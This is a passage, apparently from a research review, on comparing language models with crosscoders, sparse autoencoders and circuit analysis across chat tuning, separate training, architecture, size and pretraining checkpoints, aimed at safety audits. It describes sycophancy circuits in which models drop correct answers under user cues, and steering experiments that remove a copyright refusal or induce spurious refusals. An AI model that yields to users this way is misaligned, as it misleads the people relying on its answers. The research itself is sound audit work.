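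Over full responses, the part that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closes about as much of the gap as the features do. On the early tokens, it leaves a divergence more than twice as large as the features leave.

The dictionary captures much of how a chat model begins an answer but misses a lot of what shapes the rest. The BatchTopK crosscoder explained about 87% of the variance in the chat model's activations, so the fairly small part it left unexplained had a large effect. A reviewer could therefore read every feature in the dictionary and still miss an important change. The features and the error term each closed more than half of the gap over full responses, so their effects must partly overlap.

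### What the chat features respond to

The chat-only features in the BatchTopK crosscoder are often specific. One seems to respond when an answer needs information the model can't access. It is active on a question about the current price of gold but not on a question about what determines the price. Others respond to jokes, to requests with missing information, or to the length of answer the user wants.

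Several features relate to refusal, and each is active in different situations. One is strongly active when a user asks how to build a bomb but not when a user says they dislike French people. Another shows the reverse pattern, and a third is active after the model has already refused.

Steering with the first two features made the chat model initially refuse to explain how to make cheese. The refusal mentioned the need for specific knowledge and safety precautions with the bomb-related feature, and stereotypes with the other. Both responses still went on to discuss cheesemaking. These results show that the directions influence the chat model, but Minder and colleagues did not steer the base model with them, so the results don't show whether the base model could use them too.

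Many of these features depend on the template tokens, the markers around each turn. About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on these markers, and 67% had at least a third of their activity there. To test the markers' importance, the researchers built a hybrid that used the chat model's activations on the markers and the base model's everywhere else. This hybrid came at least as close to the chat model as one made by adding the more chat-specific half of the features.

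Chat training may therefore teach a model to collect information at the markers and use it to shape the answer. But the base model presumably had little or no training on the markers, so almost anything the chat model computes there could look new. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare the models on the same requests, written in a format both can process.

### Dictionaries that leave out the base model

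In follow-up work, members of the same team tried two simpler dictionaries, both with BatchTopK. One was an ordinary SAE trained on the chat model alone, and they then used Latent Scaling to find which of its features the base model lacked. The other was a difference SAE. Both found many more chat-specific features than the crosscoder, and these features weren't unusually frequent.

The difference SAE's features also had more influence on behaviour. Using only features with a low ratio (below 0.3 or 0.6), it closed between 40% and 60% of the prediction gap, compared with 10–20% for the crosscoder and the chat SAE. Its lead could come from having more features below those cut-offs, but a version with only 2,304 features in total still closed 37% and 55% of the gap at the two cut-offs.

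The difference SAE therefore looks like the better tool for finding behaviour that chat training changed. The longer list of features is weaker evidence that chat training created more features, because Latent Scaling uses only the tokens on which a feature is active. If chat training makes an old concept active on new text, a dictionary can give that new use its own feature. The concept is inactive in the base model on those tokens, so the feature passes the Latent Scaling test even though the concept is old.

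The crosscoder has the same problem even when it works as intended. In the decoupling example, the more informative three-feature dictionary includes a chat-only feature for the 20 tokens on which only the chat model represents the concept. Both of that feature's ratios would be zero, even though the base model represents the same concept in the same direction on 80 other tokens. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that is active in new places.

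An SAE trained on the base model should distinguish features that are new in the chat model from those the base model already had, and it is the best method for showing that a feature is old. But when the team tried this on Gemma 2 2B, they couldn't interpret the features that appeared specific to chat, so the method didn't give a usable answer. They suggest several possible reasons, including the template tokens and the size of the difference between the models.

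### Circuits that chat training reuses

Circuit studies can also detect new connections between old parts, which may not appear in a list of features. These studies often focus on attention heads. Each layer has several, and each head selects earlier tokens and copies information from them. Ordinary fine-tuning does not add heads, so a "new" head in these studies is an old one that has become important for a task.

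*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions. The prompt described which object was in each of seven boxes, and the model had to name the object in one of them. In Llama-7B, 72 attention heads could do the task as well as the whole model, with 66% accuracy. The researchers then kept these 72 heads in the fine-tuned models and replaced the output of every other head with its average. The version trained on conversations kept 97% of its accuracy, and the two versions trained on arithmetic kept 88% and 89%. Random sets of heads scored almost zero.

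The arithmetic versions reached 82% accuracy on the task, higher than Llama-7B. Prakash and colleagues traced the improvement by copying the outputs of particular heads from these models into Llama-7B. Copying only the heads that retrieve the object's name raised Llama-7B to the same accuracy. But a new search in the arithmetic versions found circuits of 175 heads, including nearly all of the original 72. Fine-tuning had strengthened an existing mechanism and also added more heads to it.

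In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in models whose behaviour had changed greatly with chat training. They gave Llama, Qwen and Gemma models a short false statement, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball, and checked whether the next answer followed it. The base models followed the statement on 65–87% of prompts, and the instruction-tuned models on 22–37%. Yet eight or nine of the ten most influential attention heads were the same before and after tuning. When the researchers turned off the five heads that contributed most to a base model following the prompt, it followed false statements 31 to 83 percentage points less often. Turning off random heads from the later layers had almost no effect.

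The most informative study of reuse, *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026), concerns sycophancy. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with a misleading cue, such as a user saying "I think the answer is B", and counted how often the cue made a model switch from the correct answer to the wrong one. In three models, eight heads accounted for most of the switches across four kinds of cue. Resetting those heads' outputs to what they were without the cue reversed 69–92% of the switches.

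Gupta and colleagues found that the prompt's format could make a chat model's tendency to abandon correct answers look new. Four of the six base models they tested rarely answered correctly in chat format, so they had few correct answers to abandon. In that format, four of the aligned models seemed more easily swayed than their base models. In plain text, which both kinds of model can read, the difference disappeared or reversed for three of those four.

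They then fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples with no misleading cues. In chat format, the resulting model was at least as easily swayed as one trained on 939,000 examples. Placing eight ordinary chat turns before the question also raised the original base model's switching rate from 22% to 69% on a selected set of questions. This is unusually strong evidence of reuse, because the model's weights had not changed. A crosscoder run on chat-formatted text might well have flagged the resulting activity as new.

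Later training still affected the behaviour. Reinforcement learning increased the influence of cues in 12 of 13 comparisons. In two pairs of models, Gupta and colleagues swapped the attention patterns in six middle layers between the checkpoints from before and after this stage. The swap moved each checkpoint's response to a suggested answer 61–73% of the way to the other's. Training had strengthened the behaviour largely by changing which tokens those layers attended to. The researchers claim only that later training did not build the circuit they identified, since it may have changed other parts of the model.

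Two other studies support this account. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that the heads carrying a user's stated opinion already existed in the Llama 3.1 8B base model. Chat training amplified them and left the heads that retrieve the answer almost unchanged. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) examined backup components, which compensate when researchers disable another part of a model. The same backups were already present in the base versions of four models, and instruction tuning strengthened them in two.

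### Where reuse may not be enough

These studies mostly used tasks that the base model could already do, which makes an existing circuit easier to find. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* argues that results from such tasks may not apply when fine-tuning teaches a model something it does badly. It examined arithmetic and other mathematics tasks on which the base models had low accuracy. Fine-tuning changed the connections between the circuits' nodes (attention heads and MLPs) two to three times as much as the nodes themselves.

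This favours new arrangements of old parts, but the method probably exaggerates the rewiring, because a small change in score can move a connection into or out of the circuit. Pandere and colleagues saw this in their own comparison, where the top 50 connections overlapped less than the top heads did, but the full rankings of connections before and after tuning still correlated at about 0.7.

Reasoning models provide better evidence that fine-tuning can add something. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking, in which a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another. They ran the Llama 3.1 8B base model on text written by a distilled reasoning model fine-tuned from it. They obtained a steering direction by comparing the base model's activations shortly before backtracking occurred in the text with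 its average activations. Adding this direction made the reasoning model backtrack more often but did not have that effect on the base model.

The same procedure on the reasoning model's own activations gave a similar direction, with a cosine of about 0.74, which also didn't make the base model backtrack. So the base model already had the direction, but something in the later layers had learned to respond to it. A comparison of features at that one layer could easily miss the change. Ward and colleagues caution that they found only part of the mechanism. The direction was active in many contexts and did not reliably predict backtracking.

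Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) go further in *Thinking Sparks!* and argue that training for reasoning produces new specialised attention heads. Distillation and fine-tuning on worked solutions added many heads to the circuits, while reinforcement learning added fewer and often dropped them later. This agrees with Venhoff and colleagues' finding that a base model can recover much more of the benefit of reinforcement learning than of distillation.

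The evidence that the added heads perform the reasoning is mixed. In a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters, turning off some of them lowered the score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 30.0% to 26.6%, or one problem out of thirty. Doing the same in the 7-billion-parameter version raised the score from 40.0% to 53.3%.

Park and colleagues also used different text to build each circuit. For each model, they used its own style of answer as the normal input and the other model's style as the altered input. Some heads may therefore have entered the circuit because the text changed, even if their function stayed the same. Building both circuits from the same text would help separate changes in function from effects of the text.

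## Comparing models trained separately, with different architectures and sizes

When a developer trains the next generation of a model from scratch, the two models share no coordinates. They may also differ in tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), number of layers and width. A crosscoder can still match their features, but the researcher must first decide which tokens and layers to compare.

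### Matching tokens, layers and widths

A crosscoder needs an activation vector from each model for the same piece of text, but tokens don't always line up when the models use different tokenizers. One tokenizer might treat "1989" as a single token while another splits it into "198" and "9". The algorithm in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* moves through both token sequences and compares their text. When the text differs, it adds the next token on the side with less text and compares again. Here it would add "9" to "198", find a match, and pair the activations at "1989" with those at "9". It always uses the last token of the matching stretch because both models have read the same text by that point.

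The algorithm worked on more than 99% of 1,000 test passages, and most of the failures were chat transcripts with unusual characters. However, it skips special tokens, presumably including the markers around each turn of a conversation. Many of the chat-only features in Gemma 2 2B were active mainly on those markers, so a comparison without them could miss much of what chat training adds. Different tokenizers might also create differences between the models. For example, a model that receives "1989" in pieces may track when it is finishing a split number, which a model that receives it as one token doesn't need to do.

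Layers are harder to match because there is no text to check them against. Jiralerspong and Bricken took a layer near the middle of each model, for example layer 12 of one and layer 16 of the other. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained a single dictionary on four models, using activations from about 85% of the way through each. When they tried the middle layers, the features from one model rebuilt another's activations with different accuracy.

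Comparing layers that don't correspond can make a concept look new when both models have it. If one model forms a concept halfway through its layers and the other forms it two thirds of the way through, a comparison of their middle layers will find it in only one. Similarity scores between layers can suggest a better match. When nobody knows which layers correspond, Lindsey and colleagues propose training the crosscoder on several layers of each model.

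Width is the easiest difference to handle, because each model has its own encoder and decoder. One encoder can take in 2,880 numbers and the other 4,096, as long as both use the same list of features. Differences in the scale of the activations can still lead to a poor fit. A crosscoder that Ognev and colleagues trained for comparison explained 68–69% of the variance in three models but only 23% in Gemma 3, probably because Gemma's activations are on an unusual scale. With such an uneven fit, a list of features exclusive to one model would be of very little use.

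### Reserving features for each model

Standard crosscoders tend to favour shared features. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained one with BatchTopK on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, and examined the 500 features most specific to each model. None of these features was strictly exclusive to one model. On average, the Llama features had a Qwen direction about an eighth as long as their Llama direction, and the Qwen features had a Llama direction about a fifth as long as their Qwen direction.

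Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC) divides the dictionary into three parts before training. One part is only for model A, another is only for model B, and the third is shared. Unlike an exclusive feature in a standard crosscoder, a reserved feature also reads only from its own model. If aᵢ and bᵢ are a feature's directions in the two models, and we leave out the constants, training minimises

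‖h_A − Σ_(A-only and shared) zᵢaᵢ‖² + ‖h_B − Σ_(B-only and shared) zᵢbᵢ‖² + αL_aux

The last term, with weight α = 0.03, keeps dictionary features from going unused. It trains features that have been inactive for 10 million tokens to explain some of the remaining error. BatchTopK limits active features to an average of 200 per token.

The researcher chooses how many features in a DFC are exclusive to each model. The main version reserved 5% of its 131,072 features for each model and shared the other 90%. A DFC trained on two identical copies of a model would still reserve about 6,550 features for each copy, and training would presumably use many of them, so the number of exclusive features doesn't measure how different two models are.

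Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the design on artificial activations made from 2,048 concepts, with 51 exclusive to each model and the rest shared. To imitate separate training, they passed model B's concepts through a random linear map and added a shift, so that a shared concept pointed in unrelated directions in the two models. They counted a concept as found if a feature's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the concept's direction.

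Averaged over five random seeds, the DFC found more of the concepts exclusive to one model than a standard crosscoder did. Its lead was largest when the dictionary had fewer entries than there were concepts, which is probably usual with real models. It also generally produced more false positives. Some were shared concepts that it assigned to only one model, and others matched no concept. Every design learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, but the DFC had the shortest delay.

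The DFC also beat a crosscoder with designated shared features, but the comparison was unfair because a designated feature must have the same direction in both models, and the random map gave shared concepts different directions. The test was also easy for crosscoders in general, because an exact linear map connected the two versions of every shared concept. Real models may represent the same concept in ways that no linear map can translate.

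Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that extra false positives are acceptable in a safety audit because missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one. That seems right if features are easy to check, but they were not easy to check in their comparison of real models.

### What the reserved features contained

They trained the DFC on 100 million pairs of activations from Llama and Qwen, half from web text and half from chat logs. Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model, described each feature based on the passages where the feature was most active. A description passed if Claude could use it to pick out the right passages at least 80% of the time. Among the reserved features, 5,129 for Qwen and 4,133 for Llama were active and had descriptions that passed.

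The researchers had more than 9,000 features, too many to study by hand, so they asked Claude to flag those related to harmful content or concerning behaviour. It flagged 251 for Qwen and 351 for Llama. Most concerned general subjects such as violence, sexual content and hacking, and had no obvious connection with either model in particular.

One Qwen feature was active on text about Chinese dissidents and human rights, and steering with it changed how closely the model followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Without steering, Qwen refused to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. Adding the feature's direction made Qwen defend the government's actions, and subtracting it made Qwen give a fuller account that mentioned civilian deaths. Narrower Qwen features concerned Taiwan, Hong Kong and China's lending to poorer countries.

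In Llama, the researchers likewise found a feature for American exceptionalism, the belief that the United States is uniquely great. Adding its direction made the model's answers more boastful about the country, while subtracting it had no effect they could interpret. Claude rated answers to 30 questions about each country at a range of steering strengths. Each feature had a strong effect in its own model, but steering the other model with the corresponding direction had almost no effect.

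Steering strength matters when judging these results. A strength of 1 adds a feature at the highest level it reached on the training text. The party-alignment feature changed answers at strengths between about half and twice that level, so the model could plausibly use it that way normally. To show that the American feature was not just about national pride, the researchers asked Llama to describe other countries while steering it. It described the United States instead, but at strengths of 4 for China, 5 for Italy and 10 for India. Those strengths are far outside the model's normal range, so these results are weaker evidence of what the feature usually does.

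The other comparison was between OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. It revealed another party-alignment feature, this time in the DeepSeek model. This is not an independent replication, because DeepSeek made that model by further training a version of Qwen3 8B.

A GPT-OSS feature for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text is the better example of discovery, because Jiralerspong and Bricken did not already know about this difference. Earlier research had led them to expect the political features. Subtracting the copyright feature's direction made GPT-OSS attempt song lyrics and book openings that it normally declined. The text was mostly invented, so the feature controlled refusal and not the model's memory of the works. Adding the direction made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

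A third feature made GPT-OSS identify itself as ChatGPT, but it did so reliably only once the steering had made the text incoherent.

### Why an exclusive direction need not be an exclusive concept

By construction, a reserved feature writes to only one model. To check whether the other model really lacked it, Jiralerspong and Bricken used stitching to compute an exclusivity score. They trained a linear map with a constant term from one model's activations to the other's, without using the crosscoder. They then translated a feature's direction through the map and steered each model with its own version on open-ended prompts such as "What's on your mind?". Claude rated how similar the effects were from 1 to 5, and the score was

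exclusivity = 6 − similarity

A score of 5 means the two models diverged completely. The comparison excluded features that had no clear effect even in their own model. Among the rest, the DFC's reserved features scored 5 more often than the most one-sided features of a standard crosscoder, while the two methods' shared features had nearly identical scores. All the political features, the copyright feature and the ChatGPT feature scored 5.

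So did features for hiking trails and severe winter weather in Llama, and for leap-year calculations and Django, a tool for building websites, in Qwen. It would be very surprising if Qwen had no representation of bad weather or if Llama had none of leap years. In one of the paper's examples, a feature made Llama describe itself as a floating island resort, while the translated direction made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". Claude correctly rated these effects as completely different, but the difference may only mean that the translation failed.

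There are two reasons to suspect that it often does. A map trained to minimise average error can neglect rarely active features. The paper's formula also adds the map's constant term to each translated direction. The constant is needed to translate a whole activation vector, but it cancels out when translating a change to one:

[W(h + αd) + c] − [Wh + c] = αWd

Including it would give every translated feature the same unrelated push. That might explain why Qwen talked repetitively about "the user" in three of the paper's five examples, whatever the feature was. The score may still help compare two kinds of crosscoder, since both face the same problem. But both the score and the finding that steering the other model had almost no effect are weak evidence that any particular feature is absent from that model.

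Duplicate features in the two models' reserved parts give a more direct reason for doubt. Both parts contained features for hacking instructions, violence, sexual content, medical misinformation and attempts to bypass safety rules. When the researchers prompted the models with such content, both refused in similar ways. The researchers suggest that the models may produce the same behaviour through different mechanisms.

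Suppose model A has one feature for hacking instructions, while model B has separate features for network attacks and malware. Adding the strengths of B's two features reproduces A's, so A's feature has a linear counterpart in B, although no single feature of B matches it. A's feature alone cannot distinguish network attacks from malware. A DFC could place all three features in the reserved parts, even though both models classify the same requests as hacking.

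The fixed sizes may encourage this. If the shared part is full and the reserved parts still have room, training can reduce the error by learning a common concept twice, once for each model. This uses an extra active feature whenever the concept appears, but the reduction in error may outweigh that.

Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that Qwen has a direction for party alignment with no direct linear counterpart in Llama. They do not claim that Llama lacks the concept. Because the exclusivity score is uncertain, even this limited claim needs a better test, such as trying to predict the feature's strength from Llama's activations. Their stronger finding is that Qwen gave answers that followed the party's line, and that changing this feature changed those answers.

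### Findings that disappeared in another run

Jiralerspong and Bricken trained the 5% version with three random seeds, and also trained one version that reserved 3% of the dictionary for each model and another that reserved 1%. These are the political features they found, with the number of runs in which each appeared:

| Feature | Three runs at 5% | All five DFC runs |
|---|---|---|
| Party alignment (Qwen) | 3 | 5 |
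| American exceptionalism (Llama) | 2 | 4 |
| Chinese lending (Qwen) | 2 | 3 |
| Hong Kong (Qwen) | 2 | 2 |
| Taiwan (Qwen) | 2 | 2 |
| South China Sea (Qwen) | 1 | 1 |
| Falun Gong, a banned religious movement (Qwen) | 1 | 1 |
| Origins of COVID-19 (Qwen) | 1 | 1 |
| Native American history (Llama) | 1 | 1 |
| Conservative attacks on opponents (Llama) | 1 | 1 |

Only the party-alignment feature appeared in every run, even though the models were the same each time. A feature's absence from one run is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it.

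The counts are also somewhat generous, because they depend on judging that features from different runs are the same. The description of the party-alignment feature mentioned Chinese activists and religious groups in one run, covered authoritarian governments in general in another, and included Cuba and Ethiopia in a third. The runs may have captured one thing in Qwen in different ways, or each may have found a different mixture of several related features.

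The standard crosscoder also found a party-alignment feature, but 1,897 other features were more specific to Qwen, so a reviewer checking them in order would probably have stopped before reaching it. This is a practical reason to use the DFC, although it also has many reserved features to check. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most of these do not reflect meaningful differences in behaviour, and they recommend the method as a first screen before steering and ordinary tests.

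In preliminary work, they also found that the DFC could perform poorly on a base model and its fine-tuned version, producing near-identical features for each. It seems better suited to models that differ a lot, but the duplicates in Llama and Qwen suggest that the same problem occurs with those models too.

### Changing only the architecture

Llama and Qwen differ in data, design and training, so the comparison cannot show which of these produced a feature. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, came closer to changing only the architecture. They trained two small five-layer models on the same billion tokens of scientific papers, code and simple stories. One was dense, so it used all its parameters on every token. The other was a mixture of experts (MoE), in which each MLP is divided into several smaller ones and a router sends each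 token to only a few of them. Both models used the same number of parameters per token, though the MoE had more in total.

A standard crosscoder trained on the third layer classified many features as shared even though their directions in the two models had a cosine near zero. Low cosines are normal between independently trained models, even for concepts they share, so Chaudhari and colleagues are wrong to infer from this that the crosscoder exaggerates how much the models share.

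They then designated some features as shared. The low penalty that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had used for such features gave poor reconstructions here, and the best setting was about 70% of the penalty on the others. The final crosscoder explained about 87% of the variance and sorted its features as follows:

| Features | Relative decoder norm | Number |
|---|---|---|
| MoE only | Below 0.3 | 910 |
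| Shared | 0.3 to 0.7 | 18,940 |
| Dense only | Above 0.7 | 3,226 |

Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the MoE learned fewer but more specialised features of its own. Their cut-offs make this conclusion hard to accept as it stands. Under their formula, which divides by the larger length, a feature counts as dense-only even if its MoE direction is almost 60% as long as its dense direction. Under Minder and colleagues' cut-off, the limit is 20%. The norms also did not form three clear clusters, so moving the cut-offs could change the counts substantially.

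The evidence on specialisation is mixed. One might expect specialised features to be active rarely. The dense-only features were active less often than the shared ones, but the MoE-only features were active more often. The paper does not examine what any of the features respond to, which would be the obvious way to check whether they are specialised.

The shared features are puzzling too. Those designated as shared had a cosine of about 1, as the design required, but some of the others pointed in exactly opposite directions in the two models. Chance would almost never produce this. The requirement itself might. Suppose a concept has direction p in one model and s in the other, and the crosscoder combines two features to represent it:

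- a designated feature that writes (p + s)/2 to both models
- another feature that writes (p − s)/2 to the first model and (s − p)/2 to the second

The features add up to exactly p and s, and the second feature's directions have a cosine of −1. If this is what happened, the opposite directions reflect the crosscoder, not the models.

The experiment's design is still valuable because few others hold the training data fixed. But it compares only one dense model with one MoE. Two dense models trained from different random seeds would also have some exclusive features, and without that comparison it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the architecture.

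### Changing the size

To study scale, Lindsey and colleagues trained one crosscoder on ten evenly spaced layers from each of three models of increasing size. Each feature therefore had 30 directions, one for each layer of each model, and the lengths of these directions formed a profile of where the feature was present. They summarised the profiles with non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates each profile as a sum of a few shared patterns, with no negative values.

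Lindsey and colleagues asked for four patterns. One covered the early layers of all three models, and another covered the late layers of all three. The other two covered the middle layers, one for the smallest model and one for the two larger models. They suggest that qualitatively new representations appear in the middle layers as models grow.

This hints at what a larger successor might contain, and it makes some sense. Whatever a model's size, its early layers have to deal with the tokens it reads and its late layers with the token it will predict, which would leave more room for new abstractions in the middle layers. If that is right, a researcher with time to study only one part of a larger successor should study those layers.

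But the smallest model also had a pattern of its own, so the larger models did not simply add features to the ones it had. They may have replaced some of its features with more detailed ones. Or the three models may spread the same processing over their layers differently, in which case the evenly spaced layers would not correspond well. Lindsey and colleagues did not examine the features behind the split, and they describe the result as very preliminary. Using a different number of patterns might also have divided the layers differently.

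### What each kind of change contributes

No study here isolates every cause, and none changes only the data between two models trained from scratch:

| Comparison | Data | Architecture | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B | Different | Different | Similar |
| GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Different | Different | Different |
| Dense model and MoE | Same | Different | Same per token, different in total |
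| Three sizes in Lindsey and colleagues | Not stated | Not stated | Different |
| Four models in *SharedSAE* | Different | Different | Similar |

The political and copyright features most likely come from the data and later training. A Chinese developer has legal reasons to control what its model says about Tiananmen, and an American developer may worry more about lawsuits over song lyrics. A change in layer design seems unlikely to produce either kind of feature. But this is an inference from what the features do, and Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about where they came from.

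The causes of differences between models are easier to separate when one model is fine-tuned from the other. Bricken and colleagues point out in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online research series, that their stage-wise method isolates the effects of data and model more clearly than a crosscoder does, but works only with two checkpoints of the same model. For separately trained models, isolating these effects would require training several versions that each differ in one respect. This is affordable for models as small as the five-layer ones, but very expensive for models the size of a new release.

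Architecture can affect how a crosscoder sorts features even when it doesn't change the model's concepts, because it can alter the scale of the activations, the depth at which a concept forms, or how often a feature is active. Size has similar effects, because a larger model has more layers to match and probably more features to fit into the dictionary.

### Two releases from the same family

No published study appears to have used a crosscoder to list what is new in a model trained separately from its predecessor. The closest is an experiment in *SharedSAE* with two generations of Alibaba's Qwen models.

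Ognev and colleagues first trained one dictionary on four base models with roughly a billion parameters each: Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. Each model had its own encoder and decoder, and its feature strengths had to help rebuild all four models' activations. The shared dictionary explained almost 97% as much variance as separate SAEs did. On the same text, an average of about 59 of each encoder's 128 strongest features were common to all four models.

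With SharedSAE, most features served all four models about equally. With the other methods that Ognev and colleagues applied to these models, features typically belonged almost entirely to one model in at least one pair. SharedSAE directly rewards sharing, so its results aren't neutral either. Still, the methods disagree too much about the same models for anyone to be comfortable counting exclusive features.

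They then froze the dictionary and attached Qwen3.5-2B, which replaces ordinary attention in three of every four blocks with linear attention, a form that needs less computation. Only the new model's encoder, decoder and constants could change. The old features reached about 97% of the explained variance of an SAE trained specifically for Qwen3.5. Some of the shared features they examined were active on the same kinds of text as before.

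This suggests that most of what such a dictionary captures carries over to a new generation. The new model's relationship to Qwen3 may have had little to do with this, however. When Ognev and colleagues left out each of the original four models in turn and attached it afterwards, the average was about 98%, even though the four came from different developers. Belonging to the same family could have given the new model an advantage that its new architecture cancelled out, but there is no sign of such an advantage in the results.

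A high score also doesn't rule out new features in Qwen3.5, especially rare ones. The frozen dictionary left about 22% of the variance in Qwen3.5 unexplained, and an SAE made for the model would have left about 20%. A researcher could train extra features on the unexplained part, then do the same for a model from an unrelated family to see how many extra features appear there too.

A new generation can also use the old features differently. Ognev and colleagues scored how closely each shared feature was tied to what a model was reading and to what it was likely to write next. Between models, the reading scores had an average correlation of 0.52 and the writing scores 0.48. A feature could therefore be active on the same passages in both Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, and count as shared, but affect the answer differently.

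## Comparing stages of one training run, including released models

Researchers can avoid most of these matching problems by taking the predecessor from the successor's own training run. An earlier checkpoint has the same tokenizer, layers and width, and later training starts from its weights, so researchers can compare activations without first deciding what corresponds to what. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) chose checkpoints from single runs so that they could attribute any change to the training itself, not to a different tokenizer, data mixture or objective.

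This cleaner comparison shows only what changed after the earlier checkpoint. Suppose a developer pretrains a new model on text that often discusses AI testing, and the model forms a feature for being tested that the previous release lacked. If the comparison begins after pretraining, both checkpoints have the feature, so the researcher won't learn that the previous release lacked it.

### When features appear in pretraining

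In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained each crosscoder on 32 checkpoints at once. They used Pythia, a family of open models with 154 public checkpoints per training run, from the random weights at step 0 to the finished model at step 143,000. They trained one crosscoder on a middle layer of a model with 160 million parameters and another on a middle layer of a model with 6.9 billion. Each feature had 32 directions, one per checkpoint, and they used the length of each direction to measure how strongly the feature was present at that checkpoint.

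Some of the features were present before any training and gradually faded. A dictionary can find features in an untrained model because even a random network responds differently to different tokens. Most of the other features began to form around step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through the run. The public snapshots near that point come from steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000, which limits how precisely anyone can date the change.

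The training loss had already fallen a long way by then. Ge and colleagues found that the models had mainly been learning how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which. More complex features tended to come later. Features that respond to the previous token mostly appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features, which help a model repeat a sequence from earlier in the text, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. But the trend was weak. Across 100 features, complexity as rated by Claude Sonnet 4 had a correlation of 0.31 with the step at which the feature peaked, so timing accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in complexity.

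Once formed, most features lasted for more than 60% of the 32 snapshots. A feature that forms at step 1,000 can be present in at most 21 of them, or 66%, so most features survived nearly to the end of training.

Their directions were less stable. The directions before and after step 1,000 were nearly perpendicular, and after that they turned more slowly. Matching features by direction across that point would therefore make almost all of them look new. Some of the apparent turn may mean little, though, because a barely formed feature has a very short vector, whose direction could be mostly noise.

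All of this depends on whether a direction's length measures a feature's presence. To check, Ge and colleagues trained a linear probe on each snapshot's activations to predict when a feature would be active. This is close to the test for a linear counterpart, since a probe that succeeds on an early snapshot shows that the information was already there. The probes' errors had an average correlation of −0.87 with the direction's length, so the probes tended to predict better when the direction was longer.

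That supports the measure, but less strongly than it appears to, because most features formed at about the same time, and any two quantities that both change around step 1,000 will correlate across the run. A stricter check would test whether the length still predicts the probe's error among snapshots from the same period, or among features at a single snapshot.

*Learning to Read Out* (2026) found similar timing by examining weights instead of activations. It tracked the unembedding matrix, which converts a model's final activation vector into a score for every possible next token. In Pythia, the matrix's main directions moved most between steps 128 and 512, just before a reorganisation that the paper dates to steps 512 to 1,600. The agreement is encouraging, but both studies used Pythia, and the timing could depend on how its developers trained it.

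### Present in a model, or important to a task

Bayazit and colleagues studied when features start to matter for grammar. They tested whether three open models with about a billion parameters each (Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM) preferred verbs that agreed with their subjects. Pythia's accuracy rose from near chance to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training (roughly steps 64 to 2,000). This period includes the turning point Ge and colleagues found.

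The researchers trained crosscoders on two or three checkpoints at a time, chosen where accuracy or activations changed sharply. They then estimated each feature's indirect effect (IE) at each checkpoint, meaning how much the model's preference for the correct verb would fall if the feature's strength were zero:

IE = m(feature removed) − m(feature present), where m = log p(wrong verb) − log p(right verb)

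For two checkpoints, the relative indirect effect is

RelIE = |IE_later| / (|IE_earlier| + |IE_later|)

If removing a feature shifts m by 0.1 at the earlier checkpoint and 0.3 at the later one, the score is 0.75. The formula ignores signs, so a feature that helps by 0.2 at one checkpoint and hurts by 0.2 at the other scores 0.5, the same as a feature whose effect didn't change. Bayazit and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients instead of removing each feature, and they acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee a causal relationship.

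In Pythia, the features that mattered after 1 billion tokens included detectors for word fragments such as "-ans" and "-ists". A feature for plural nouns describing people had become important by 4 billion tokens, and features for prepositions and for nouns formed from verbs had become important by the end of training. The important features kept changing after 4 billion tokens even though accuracy hardly changed, so a behavioural test would have missed these later changes.

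In BLOOM's early checkpoints, features were often specific to one language, such as one for the main verb in English. Later checkpoints had more features that worked across languages, including one for relative pronouns in Arabic, English, French, Portuguese and Spanish. The most important features for different languages overlapped more by the end of training, especially among languages written in the Latin script. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features with other languages, and most of those Hindi shared were for punctuation and brackets.

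Token detectors faded here, while most features persisted in Ge and colleagues' study. Both findings can be right because they rest on different measures. If a model kept a detector for "-ists" but came to rely on better features to choose a verb, the detector's RelIE would fall, while the length of its direction could stay the same.

RelIE is the more useful measure for an auditor who already has a behaviour to explain, because it discards the many features that don't affect that behaviour. Its weakness for an open-ended search, as with any test, is that someone must choose the task first. Bayazit and colleagues also warn that their conclusions depend on which checkpoints they chose and that features from the earliest checkpoints are hard to interpret.

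### Tool use and a single feature

Later stages of training are shorter and have clearer purposes, so it should be easier to connect a new feature with a new behaviour. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues, 2026) attempts this for tool calls, the structured requests a model makes to run an outside program. It compares the base model Qwen2.5-3B with a version that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning (RL) to make such calls.

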